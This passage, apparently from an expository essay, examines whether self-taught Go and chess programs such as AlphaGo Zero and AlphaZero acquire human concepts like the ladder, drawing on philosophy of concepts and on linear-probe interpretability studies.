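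These results support a weaker version of the third premise. Most moves are bad, so people and programs converge on the good ones, but where several moves are good, the choice among them can depend on accidents of history or on the random seed. AlphaGo Zero's new variation of the 3-3 invasion comes from a single run. That the program came to favor it suggests that the variation is playable, but is much weaker evidence that it's better than the one people knew.

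Repeated runs also can't fully show whether a pattern comes from the game or from the way the program learns. The four runs used different random numbers but the same network design and the same search, so a habit that comes from the training method would show up in every run. McGrath and colleagues also studied only the settings that produced the strongest program, and they note that other settings would change when the familiar openings appeared.

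McGrath and colleagues think the order in which AlphaZero learned its skills does come from its search. Kramnik compared games between versions from different stages and noticed that the program seemed to acquire tactical skill, such as winning a piece by force, before positional skill, which involves advantages that take many moves to matter. Human beginners often learn in that order too. McGrath and colleagues suggest that an untrained network spreads its probability over so many moves that the search can't look far ahead in any line. As the network learns to ignore bad moves, the search gets deeper and can find long-term advantages.

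To test this, they had different versions of the program play each other from ten tactical and ten positional openings. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the program gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 in the tactical openings and 123 in the positional ones. If positional skill came later, we would expect the positional openings to show the larger gain in this second stage. The experiment gives little support to Kramnik's impression, although the proposed explanation may still be right.

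There would be better evidence that the game matters more than the learner if a program that works differently from these Go programs found the same patterns. Tesauro's first backgammon networks come closest so far. Without using tree search or hand-made features, they learned some of what human players are taught, but they learned only elementary patterns, and backgammon is a different game from Go.

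### Do different networks represent the same things?

Two learners may choose the same moves for different reasons. McGrath and colleagues found that human chess concepts developed in much the same way in two runs of AlphaZero, but that comparison, too, was between networks of the same design.

A more general proposal comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They suggest that as neural networks get larger and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They took pictures with captions, gave the pictures to image networks and the captions to language models, and compared which items each network placed close together. For every item i, the score is

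sᵢ = |Nₖᵃ(i) ∩ Nₖᵇ(i)| / k,

where Nₖᵃ(i) and Nₖᵇ(i) are the sets of its k nearest neighbours in the two networks. If k is 10 and the sets have two items in common, the score is 0.2. The average over all items rose as the language models got better, but it only reached 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to find simple solutions. The paper limits this argument to systems that must do well at many tasks, because a specialised system may find shortcuts that have little to do with reality. A Go program is about as specialised as a system can be. Superhuman Go is so demanding that it might also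 leave few workable representations, but this extends the argument to a case the paper excludes.

The evidence for the hypothesis has since become more doubtful. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity go up just because networks are wider or have more layers to compare. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions and measured how high the mismatched pairs scored. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed to a significant degree on which items are neighbours.

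Even this agreement may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 pairs. In such a small collection, two networks may pick the same picture of a car as the nearest neighbour because there is no closer match. With 15 million items, the score for one pair of networks fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores didn't drop this way when both networks worked with images or both worked with text. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

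Researchers still disagree about how much convergence is left. Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off in recent language models, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that it continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relations among items converge across the whole collection, not just among close neighbours, but that agreement is much weaker when the test requires the distances to match.

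All this work is on images and language. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls the hypothesis largely unexplored for models of how actions change a situation, which is closer to what happens in a game. We can't conclude from this work that AlphaGo Zero and a professional represent a corner in the same way.

The studies suggest that testing such a claim by comparing Go programs would require untrained networks as a baseline, because two networks can look similar before they have learned anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found that untrained ones were more alike than trained ones, with scores of 0.864 and 0.612 on a scale where 1 means the same structure. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure is sensitive to network size, so the exact values need some caution. McGrath and colleagues' comparison is less exposed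 to the baseline problem because they followed concepts as they developed during training.

Networks can also differ internally when their performance is nearly the same. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of networks with different training histories went through the same further training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy, but their internal representations still differed measurably and they disagreed on about 3 per cent of individual predictions. If this also happens in Go, two programs could play the same joseki equally often while responding to different features of the position.

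The conclusion that AlphaGo Zero learned the structure of the game can mean two things. It may mean that the program's moves reliably depend on which sequences work, and the match with human play is good evidence for that. It may also mean that the program represents the reasons they work, such as the value of a wall or the safety of a group. Shared moves can't show whether it does, because the program could play the same 3-3 invasion as a person either way.

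## What would count as having a concept of Go and not only playing well?

Whether a program that plays the 3-3 invasion also has the concepts a person would use to explain it depends partly on what having a concept involves. Philosophers have given several answers, and a Go program could have a concept according to one and not another. The ladder is a good case for comparing these answers because the rules settle whether a ladder works, so we can check whether a player judges it correctly.

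### Concepts as abilities

On one view, concepts are abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Dummett, Kenny, Bennett and Hacker as defenders of this view. In its example, having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. A player would then have the concept of a ladder if they could reliably tell ladders that work from ladders that fail, and drew the right conclusions, such as not to run with a stone that can't get away.

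The simplest account of having a concept requires only sorting, not inferences, and is too easy to satisfy. A few lines of code can count liberties and pick out every chain in atari without a mistake, but hardly anyone would say the code has the concept of atari. Marchi and Newen (2024) similarly object in *Concepts are specifically structured and handled mental files* that if a minimal capacity for recognition were enough, we couldn't distinguish having a concept from the selective responses of many simple and inflexible organisms and machines.

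### Concepts as internal representations

Cognitive scientists usually think of a concept as something inside the thinker. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes concepts as mental representations, meaning physical things in the brain, and perhaps the body, that refer to things in the world and store what we learn about them. In a Go program, the counterpart would be a pattern of network activity that stands for "this ladder works" and affects which moves the program chooses.

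A pattern of activity in the network could also occur alongside ladders without representing them. Philosophers such as Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan hold that a state represents something when its function is to carry information about it. AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the search's moves and the winner, and both can depend on a ladder. If training strengthened a pattern because it tracked working ladders, the pattern would represent them, and the network would be in error whenever the pattern appeared without one. A pattern that responded to any long diagonal row of stones would also correlate with ladders, but tracking them wouldn't be its function.

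A ladder consists only of stones on a board and the moves the rules allow, and a Go program deals with both directly. People sometimes doubt that a language model can have the concept of a cat because it has only dealt with text, but that doubt has little force here.

### Concepts as parts of thoughts

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a stricter condition in 1982, the generality constraint. If a thinker can think that a is F and that b is G, they must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that the black group is caught in a ladder and that the white group has two eyes must also be able to think that the white group is caught in a ladder and that the black group has two eyes.

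In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related point about systematicity, which *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains with the usual example that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that neural networks don't explain this property, because one can wire a network to have it or to lack it. They proposed instead that thought is built from reusable parts, like a language. Kenneth Aizawa later showed that this explanation has the same problem, because a machine can have separate symbols for John, Mary and loving without its program having to produce both sentences.

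*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking why minds of a certain kind all have the whole family of related thoughts, not whether a neural network can behave systematically. They accepted that a network could implement a system of symbols. A Go program that coped with every combination of ladders and eyes could therefore meet Evans's requirement without answering their question. They would also have little interest in its activations because, according to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), they considered the internal states of a network that merely implements symbols irrelevant to psychology.

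Go networks have some systematicity built in. AlphaGo Zero's filters and the way its input presents the board let it apply much of what it learns about a black chain in one corner to a white chain in another. Combining a ladder with a ko is therefore a harder test for such a network than simply swapping colours or corners.

Elisabeth Camp distinguishes a weaker and a stronger way to satisfy Evans's constraint. In the weaker version, an animal that can represent a green fruit and a blue bug would also represent a blue fruit if it saw one. In the stronger version, the thinker can form the new combination without seeing anything that prompts it. Camp suggests that many animals have only the weaker capacity. Danón (2022), in *Conceptual recombination and stimulus-independence in non-human animals*, argues that intermediate degrees are possible.

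### The parrot and the waiter

Newen and Bartels (2007), in *Animal minds and the possession of concepts*, developed an account for animals without language. It requires more than sorting, but less than full thoughts. They distinguish nonconceptual, conceptual and propositional representations, and argue that grey parrots and apes reach the conceptual level. Newen and Bartels set four conditions for having a concept such as red:

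- The animal represents redness in a stable way across a range of objects.
- It can also represent other properties of the same object, such as its shape.
- It can pick out the redness without the redness itself having to stand out.
- It represents red as a colour, so the concept has a place among related ones.

*Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how* uses Alex, a grey parrot trained by Irene Pepperberg, as its main example. It reports that when Alex saw a green, round object and heard either "What color?" or "What shape?", his answer fitted the question. Because the object was the same both times, the sight of it alone couldn't explain his answer.

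The same paper imagines a waiter who balances coffee cups of every shape without spilling and without attending to their shapes. Then someone tells him there are two kinds, tall cylinders and flat bowls. He begins to notice which kind he is carrying and how differently he handles them. He balances the cups no better than before, but he now sorts his movements by the shape of the cup. A program's skill with ladders could be like the waiter's skill before he learned of the two kinds.

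For the ladder, the four conditions would require a player to recognise it whichever way it runs, and to represent other things about the chain, such as its size. The player would also have to attend to whichever of these matters at the time, and treat the ladder as one of several ways to capture stones. AlphaGo Zero can't answer questions, but an experimenter could change the rest of the board so that the best move depends first on whether the ladder works and then on how big the chain is, much as Pepperberg changed the question.

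Marchi and Newen have since added that, to have a concept, a thinker must tell members of the category from a rich enough range of other things. A child who has only begun to generalise over a toy car's colour and texture doesn't yet have the concept CAR. Similarly, recognising the zigzag of stones isn't enough to have the concept of a ladder, because a chain that will escape makes the same zigzag as one that will be captured.

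### The definition in machine learning

Researchers who look inside game networks use a much thinner definition. For McGrath and colleagues, a concept is any function, chosen by the user, that assigns a number to each position:

c: ℝ^d → ℝ,

where ℝ^d contains the lists of d numbers that encode positions for the network. One of their examples is 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 otherwise. A ladder concept could be 1 if White can capture a certain chain in a ladder and 0 if not.

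Defining a concept as a function that assigns a number to each position is practical because a computer can calculate that number for 100,000 positions, and researchers can then look for it in the network. But the researchers choose the function, so defining it doesn't show that the program has the concept. The definition also includes functions that are useless to any player, such as one that equals 1 whenever the number of black stones is prime. Nor does it distinguish between ways of getting the number, since a person who follows a ladder's diagonal by eye and a program that plays out the whole chase compute the same function.

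### A player with every reply stored

Watching a program make good moves may not settle whether it has a concept of Go. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, gives the best-known argument against judging by behavior alone, though he is writing about intelligence in general. He imagines a machine that always gives sensible answers in typed conversations of up to an hour, but which he says has "the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which one side's remarks are sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After each reply from the judge, it does the same with the conversations that match everything so far.

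A program could play Go by looking up each move in a table that lists a good reply to every position, along with enough of the preceding moves to deal with ko. If someone put a stone in a ladder's path, the program would find the right move in a different row. But no part of the table is about ladders. The rows are independent, so erasing the row for one ladder wouldn't affect the row for the same ladder shifted one line to the right. From its moves alone, we couldn't distinguish this program from a player who knows what a ladder is.

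Nobody could build such a table. Each of the 361 points can be empty or hold a black or white stone, which gives 3³⁶¹, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷², arrangements, though not all are legal. Block considers the same objection to his own machine, which might need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ stored conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

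Size does matter for real programs. Even if every game in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run had reached the maximum length, the run would have covered only about 3.5 billion positions. In later games, the program must nearly always have faced positions for which it couldn't have stored a reply. It could still have relied on memory in the openings, where the same positions recur. Block suggests that a machine with relatively few stored conversations and a bag of tricks might do as well as most people in his test.

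A student who has memorised joseki can play the attach and draw back sequence correctly to the last move, and the record looks just like that of a player who knows what each move is for. But if White departs from the sequence, or a nearby stone makes it a bad choice, the student has no idea what to do. A changed position exposes the student because their memory is limited, whereas no position would expose a player who had the complete table.

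Block says that all the intelligence his machine shows belongs to the programmers who supplied its replies, but nobody supplied AlphaGo Zero with moves. He also accepts that a machine with general mechanisms for learning could be intelligent in its own right. But he thinks his machine would be no more intelligent if its stored conversations had come into existence by themselves. By that reasoning, if self-play left a program with only a huge table, the program would be no more intelligent than a toaster, even though it had produced its own replies.

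### The reply that abilities are enough

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle would have resisted looking for concepts behind behaviour this way. Block reports that Ryle held in 1949 that having a disposition does not mean being in a particular state. On this view, the brittleness of glass is just the fact that it breaks easily, not a hidden cause of its breaking. By the same reasoning, having the concept of a ladder just means being able to do what people who know ladders can do. Michael Dummett wrote that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we could credit it with the same implicit knowledge as a human speaker, even if it worked quite differently inside.

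A follower of Ryle can answer the table example by requiring more abilities. The table player can't make up a ladder problem for a beginner or adapt to a small change in the rules, so it lacks much of what we expect from someone who knows ladders. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, similarly argues that the original machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, whatever its internal processes. Block would answer by enlarging the table. He argues that a robot could in principle store a suitable response to every possible sequence of sights and sounds, so there would be no further ability to require.

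Nobody can build a device that stores all its answers, and the two sides disagree less about actual programs than they seem to. A program that can't store all its answers but still has a wide range of suitable abilities probably has some internal structure that those abilities share. A follower of Ryle can also use evidence about its internal workings to predict what it would do in positions that nobody has tried. The two sides would still disagree about a program that handled every ladder correctly through hundreds of unrelated tricks, each for a different part of the board. Ryle's follower could credit it with the concept, but someone who thinks of concepts as representations might not.

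Block doesn't require a program to work as people do. He imagines Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films, but whose minds work on quite different principles. He says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument excludes only certain kinds of processing, such as looking everything up. A Go program could therefore have the concept of a ladder without following a diagonal across the board.

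### Six tests on one ladder

These accounts suggest six tests.

| Test | What to check | Accounts that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cases | Whether the player tells working ladders from failing ones | Concepts as abilities; Newen and Bartels |
| Internal encoding | Whether something inside the player tracks the difference | Concepts as representations; Fodor and Pylyshyn; Newen and Bartels |
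| Causal use | Whether the player's moves depend on that encoding | Concepts as representations |
| Generalisation | Whether the player copes with unfamiliar ladders | Concepts as abilities; Newen and Bartels |
| Recombination | Whether the player can combine ladders with other concepts | Evans; Fodor and Pylyshyn; in a modest form, Newen and Bartels |
| Explanation | Whether the player can give the reason | None in words, though the abilities view includes drawing inferences |

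Passing a test can be evidence of having a concept even on an account of concepts that doesn't require passing it. We rarely test people this thoroughly, because someone who passes one or two of these tests usually passes the others. That may not hold for machines. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk on language systems, suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system.

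In the ladder described earlier, White chases a black stone on D4 towards the upper right. If Black's only other stone nearby is on D16, in the upper left corner, it has no effect on the chase, and White captures everything if Black runs with E4. If that stone is on Q16 instead, the position around D4 is the same, but the chase ends in disaster for White. A player who has the concept will change plans accordingly. Black can now run, so if it is White's turn, capturing at E4 is urgent, whereas before White could have played elsewhere.

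To test whether a player can sort positions, an experimenter would mix in some that look similar but have a different answer. A black stone on Q12, four lines below Q16, is too far from the path to help Black. A white stone on Q16 doesn't help Black either. A player who has only learned to watch for stones in the upper right will get these positions wrong.

Moving the stone from D16 to Q16 changes the network's input, so its activity changes too. The network internally encodes whether a ladder works only if something in that activity differs consistently between ladders that work and ladders that fail, wherever they are on the board and whichever stone decides them. The stones in the input already determine the answer, so the test is whether the network has worked it out in a form that its later layers can use.

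To test whether the network's outputs depend on this encoding, an experimenter can leave the stone on D16, where the ladder works, and change the internal activity to what it would normally be if the ladder failed. If the network relies on the encoding, it should now give E4 a higher probability and rate Black's chances higher. If its outputs stay the same, the encoding may be a by-product. This test would also expose the table player, because rewriting its row for this position would not change how it plays any other ladder.

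The student with the memorised joseki can't generalise. An experimenter could test a program for this ability by starting ladders in the middle of the board or putting the decisive stone where players seldom have one. A person who understands ladders could even handle a 25-by-25 board straight away, since the diagonal just continues. A network built for a 19-by-19 image couldn't take in that position, but this failure wouldn't show whether it understands ladders.

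As an example of recombination, suppose Q16 is empty and Black needs a threat for a ko elsewhere. A black stone on Q16 would threaten to rescue D4, so it may work as the ko threat. To find the move for that reason, a player has to combine the ladder, the threat and the ko. A program has Camp's weaker capacity if it responds correctly when such a position comes up. The stronger capacity would involve thinking of the stone on Q16 before it is there. AlphaGo Zero's tree search considers positions that aren't on the board, but the network then evaluates each one like any other input, so it isn't clear that this amounts to forming the combination spontaneously.

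A person could explain why a black stone on Q16 rescues the chain. AlphaGo Zero can't output words, so its inability to explain the move is weak evidence that it lacks the concept, and a student could recite the explanation without being able to use it. Newen and Bartels discuss a related ability that doesn't need language, which is detecting some of one's own mistakes in applying a concept. They accept this requirement from Colin Allen but reject Donald Davidson's stronger one, that a creature needs the concept of a belief before it can have beliefs. For example, a player who has begun to run and then sees that the stone on Q16 is white should stop. AlphaGo Zero's search can overrule the network's first choice, which at least resembles noticing a mistake. Without the search, the network evaluates the position once and can't reconsider.

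## Can human concepts be found inside the networks?

AlphaGo Zero can't explain its moves, but anyone with a copy of a similar network can record every number it computes between the board position it takes as input and the move probabilities and value it outputs. To find out whether those numbers encode a concept, researchers usually use a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the concept from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying neural networks, counts probes among the most widely used. Researchers first developed them for language, for example to test whether a network encodes a word's part of speech.

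### How a linear probe works

The network processes a position in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. To probe one layer for the concept of a working ladder, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Choose many positions that contain a ladder.
2. Label each position 1 if the ladder works and 0 if it fails.
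3. Run the positions through the trained network, leaving its parameters alone, and record the layer's activations z for each one.
4. Find the weights w and the constant b that bring σ(w·z + b) as close as possible to the labels.
5. Test the formula on positions that played no part in the fitting.

The product w·z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) then turns w·z + b into a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the ladder works. Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose there are only two, with weights 2 and −1, and that b is −1. A position with activations 3 and 1 gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, and σ(4) is 0.98, so the probe predicts a working ladder. A position with activations 1 and 3 gives 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, and σ(−2) is 0.12.

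The formula is deliberately simple. A powerful enough probe could work out the ladder from the positions of the stones, and we would then learn nothing about the network from the probe's success. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) allows only simple functions for this reason. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can't play out the ladder move by move.

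Strictly speaking, no layer contains information that the board lacks. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted picture, which holds as much information as the original but is much harder to understand. A probe therefore measures how easy a concept is to read at a certain layer, and the score means little without something to compare it with. Researchers use three comparisons:

- **The raw board.** A probe fitted to the network's input shows how much the layers have added.
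- **An untrained network.** Random parameters already combine the stones in thousands of ways, and some of these combinations may happen to suit the concept.
- **Random targets.** If a probe can also predict meaningless labels, its success has little to do with the concept.

A probe can also fail because the researcher is looking for the wrong concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a well-known case in which researchers tried to determine from an Othello network's internal state whether each of the board's 64 squares was empty, black or white. Linear probes made many errors, while more complex ones reduced the error rate to 1.7 per cent. In a later study, linear probes succeeded too. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), this network often represents a disc more naturally as "mine" or "theirs" than as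 black or white. Go networks like AlphaGo Zero are less likely to cause this confusion, because their input already presents the board from the perspective of the player to move.

### Go terms in teachers' comments

In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) probed Go networks for the terms that teachers use. They collected about 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, a service where stronger players volunteered to comment on weaker players' games from 1994 to 2016. The 9,524 games on full-size boards contain 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

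Tomlin and colleagues recorded which of 30 common Go terms, such as "ko" and "joseki", and 60 control words each comment contained. Half of the control words were the most frequent words in the comments, such as "the" and "white". The other half, such as "trying" and "fine", were about as common as the Go terms. The probe used the network's activations for a position to predict whether the comment on that position contained a given word.

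They probed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's self-taught replication, and a second network that had learned to predict moves from 228,000 human games. The second network reached 1 kyu on an online server, just below the amateur dan grades.

Accuracy would be a poor score here. Even the most common Go terms occur in only about one comment in thirty, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right about 97 per cent of the time. Tomlin and colleagues instead used ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen comment with the word than to a randomly chosen one without it.

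Suppose the probe gives 0.9 and 0.4 to two positions whose comments contain "ko", and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three whose comments lack it. Pairing each "ko" position with each of the others makes six pairs. The probe ranks all of them correctly except 0.4 and 0.6, so its score is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Tomlin and colleagues fitted probes to every layer and reported the score of the best one.

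| Word | Network trained on human games | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "Opponents" (a control word) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Fuseki (the opening) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Influence | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Atari | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Alive | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Territory | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

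The Go terms averaged 0.68 for the human-trained network and 0.70 for ELF OpenGo, and were significantly easier to predict than the control words. They were also easier to predict from the human-trained network than from an untrained one of the same design. Tomlin and colleagues don't report this comparison for ELF OpenGo, the network most relevant to self-taught concepts.

Three of the four best-predicted Go terms, "pincer", "joseki" and "fuseki", belong to the opening. Comments on a nearly empty board are more likely to mention opening terms, and a probe can detect such a board by giving every stone the same weight, which amounts to counting stones. Counting can't fully explain the results, because most terms were easier to predict from the middle and later layers than from the raw board, where counting stones is just as easy. But the table doesn't separate how much of a score comes from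 counting stones and how much from recognising a pincer.

Another reason for caution is that the word "opponents" was easier to predict from ELF OpenGo than "joseki" or "ko", though nobody would say that a Go program has a concept of that word. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that it tends to appear alongside certain Go concepts. The games also have about 48 comments each, and neighbouring positions look alike, so a probe can do better just by recognising the game unless all the comments on a game are kept on the same side of the split between training and test data. Tomlin and colleagues don't mention doing this.

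The low scores are equally hard to interpret. ELF OpenGo could hardly beat professionals without keeping track of which groups are alive, yet "alive" scored only 0.67. The probe predicts what a teacher will mention, which is only loosely connected with what is on the board. A teacher doesn't mention that a group is alive when both players can see it, and may mention a ko that never happened in the game.

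To get around this, Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules that label four patterns directly: cuts, eyes, ladders and walls. With these labels, the average scores rose to 0.96 for the human-trained network and 0.98 for ELF OpenGo. The patterns were easiest to read from the early layers, and the teachers' terms from the later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers contain more abstract features, like those teachers talk about. That is plausible, since a few small filters can detect a wall, defined here as four stones of one colour in a row, whereas influence depends on much more of the board.

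Ladders had by far the lowest scores of the four patterns and were easier to detect in ELF OpenGo than in the human-trained network, which often misplayed them. But the label doesn't depend on whether a ladder works. It marks any point that is the last liberty of a chain and where playing would give the chain exactly two liberties. In the ladder from D4 described earlier, E4 meets that condition whether Black's distant stone is on Q16, where it rescues the chain, or on D16, where it doesn't. A perfect score would therefore show only that the network registers that a chase can start or continue, not that it can predict the outcome, which is what a player needs to know.

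The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97, so words that were easy to predict from one were nearly always easy to predict from the other. The comments alone could produce much of this correlation. Teachers use "up" and "force" in many senses, so these words would be hard to predict from any network, while "pincer" nearly always means the same thing. The correlation therefore does not by itself show that a program trained on human games and a self-taught one arrive at the same concepts.

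The differences between the networks don't clearly come from their training either. ELF OpenGo scored noticeably higher on "ko", "eye" and "atari", but the human-trained network received liberty counts and information about ko directly, while ELF OpenGo received some of the preceding positions. Tomlin and colleagues suspect that this difference in inputs explains part of the gap, but note that it wouldn't explain the gap for "overplay" (a move that is too aggressive), where playing strength might matter.

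### Chess concepts over a million training steps

McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero avoids the problem of unreliable comments because a computer calculated all the labels. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a version of the chess engine that AlphaZero had beaten. These include material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and the total score. Many have separate versions for each side and for different phases of the game. They wrote another 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once and how many pawns have no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files.

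McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games. They fitted each probe to as many as 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000 others. They did this for each of the network's 20 layers at many points during a million training steps. Because the positions stayed the same, any change in a probe's score had to come from a change in the network.

Each layer has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, so a probe could easily fit accidental patterns. To prevent this, McGrath and colleagues made large weights costly. For a concept with numerical values c, the probe minimises

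(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ(Σ|wᵢ| + |b|),

where N is the number of positions and λ is a small constant. The second part pushes most weights to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the activations.

The score for these concepts is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value of the concept. A probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If a probe's squared errors add up to a quarter of what predicting the average would give, it scores 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing again gives 0 and an accuracy of 90 per cent gives 0.8.

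Many concepts were easier to read from the trained network's layers than from its input. Stockfish's total score, the engine's overall evaluation of a position, was hard to predict from the layers until about 16,000 training steps. The r² of the predictions then rose, exceeding 0.75 at layer 10 by 64,000 steps, and levelled off around 128,000. Many other concepts became easier to read from around 32,000 steps, roughly when the network was adopting the standard openings.

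Concepts also became readable at different depths. One yes-or-no concept is whether the opponent could checkmate in one move if it were their turn. In the trained network, this became easier to read with each successive layer, which suggests that, at least for this threat, the network works out some of the opponent's possible moves before the tree search begins.

In well-trained networks, Stockfish's terms for material, threats and imbalance (which compares the two sides' combinations of pieces) were easiest to read at an early layer and much harder to read in later ones. McGrath and colleagues think the network may use this information in an intermediate step and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Someone who examined only the last layer might wrongly conclude that the network had never represented threats.

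Some concepts were hard to read at every layer, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's bishop. A few others scored close to zero throughout. A disproportionate number of the poorly read concepts concerned pawns, which may be a fault of the probes. There are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe may have to collect information about them from many squares. That takes more weights, which the penalty discourages.

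McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The evaluation function in Stockfish does not have to account for this capture, because Stockfish's search follows an exchange of pieces further before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's network has more need to account for it. The probe's errors therefore seem to reflect a systematic difference between the network's evaluation and Stockfish's human-designed one, though the two agree on most positions.

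The researchers then did the reverse, trying to predict AlphaZero's value output from human concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the fitted weights approached the values that beginners learn (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen) by about 128,000 steps. With six of Stockfish's broader terms, material started to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000. People learn chess in a similar order, but the fit doesn't show that the network calculates its value by adding up these terms. Players with more mobile pieces tend to win, so mobility would help predict any good estimate of the winner.

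These results are stronger evidence of human concepts in a self-taught network than the Go results, partly because the labels are precise and McGrath and colleagues followed the network throughout its training. Many Go concepts are harder to label precisely. Nobody has a formula for influence that players would accept, and Tomlin and colleagues didn't try to write one.

### When a probe succeeds for the wrong reason

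The network may contain something that usually goes along with a concept instead of the concept itself. For example, if most of the failing ladders in the data fail because of a stone in the opposite corner, a probe could score well just by detecting that stone. Testing the probe on new positions from the same source wouldn't expose the mistake, because the stone and the failing ladder would go together there too. Exposing it would take look-alike positions such as those in the ladder test described earlier. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their own probes.

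A successful probe does not show that the network uses the feature the probe detects. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) notes that a probe may predict a feature that has no causal relationship with the network's output. McGrath and colleagues write that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

Changing the position does not always solve the problem, because changing one chess concept can change another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from check. Moving the queen to where the opponent can't capture it puts the king in check, so two concepts change at once. Changing the activations instead, as in the ladder test, may produce a combination that never occurs in normal play.

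There is also no natural value of r² above which a network has a concept. McGrath and colleagues find a sharp rise in r² during training more convincing than any fixed threshold. Such a rise makes it unlikely that the concept can be read from the activations by luck, since the untrained network had just as many activations. But r² could rise just as sharply if the network had learned only something correlated with the concept.

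### Looking without a list of concepts

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought of and labelled, which is a serious limitation when studying a program that may have discovered something new. Some researchers have therefore looked for structure in the networks first and then checked whether people recognise it.

McGrath and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's chess network using non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by adding up a few recurring patterns. AlphaZero's layers have 256 activations for every square of the chessboard, and the method reduced them to 36 patterns per layer, or 720 for the whole network. Some were easy to recognise. One marked the squares that pieces could reach diagonally, and another, in the third layer, seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Most of the patterns in the later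 layers remain unexplained.

A Go network can also store information in forms that no player would think of. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 analysis of Leela Zero, examined the last part of the network, which turns activations into a move and a value. It found that information about who is winning lies in checkerboard patterns across the board, and information about whether to pass lies along the top edge.

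A comment under that article gives a more familiar example from a smaller Go network. The commenter displayed some of the network's activations on the board and found a pattern that a Go player would recognise as predicted territory. The network had learned only to predict the next move in human games, without being given the score or the winner. Since it learned from human games, this isn't a rediscovery, but it shows that something like territory can appear in a network not trained to estimate it.

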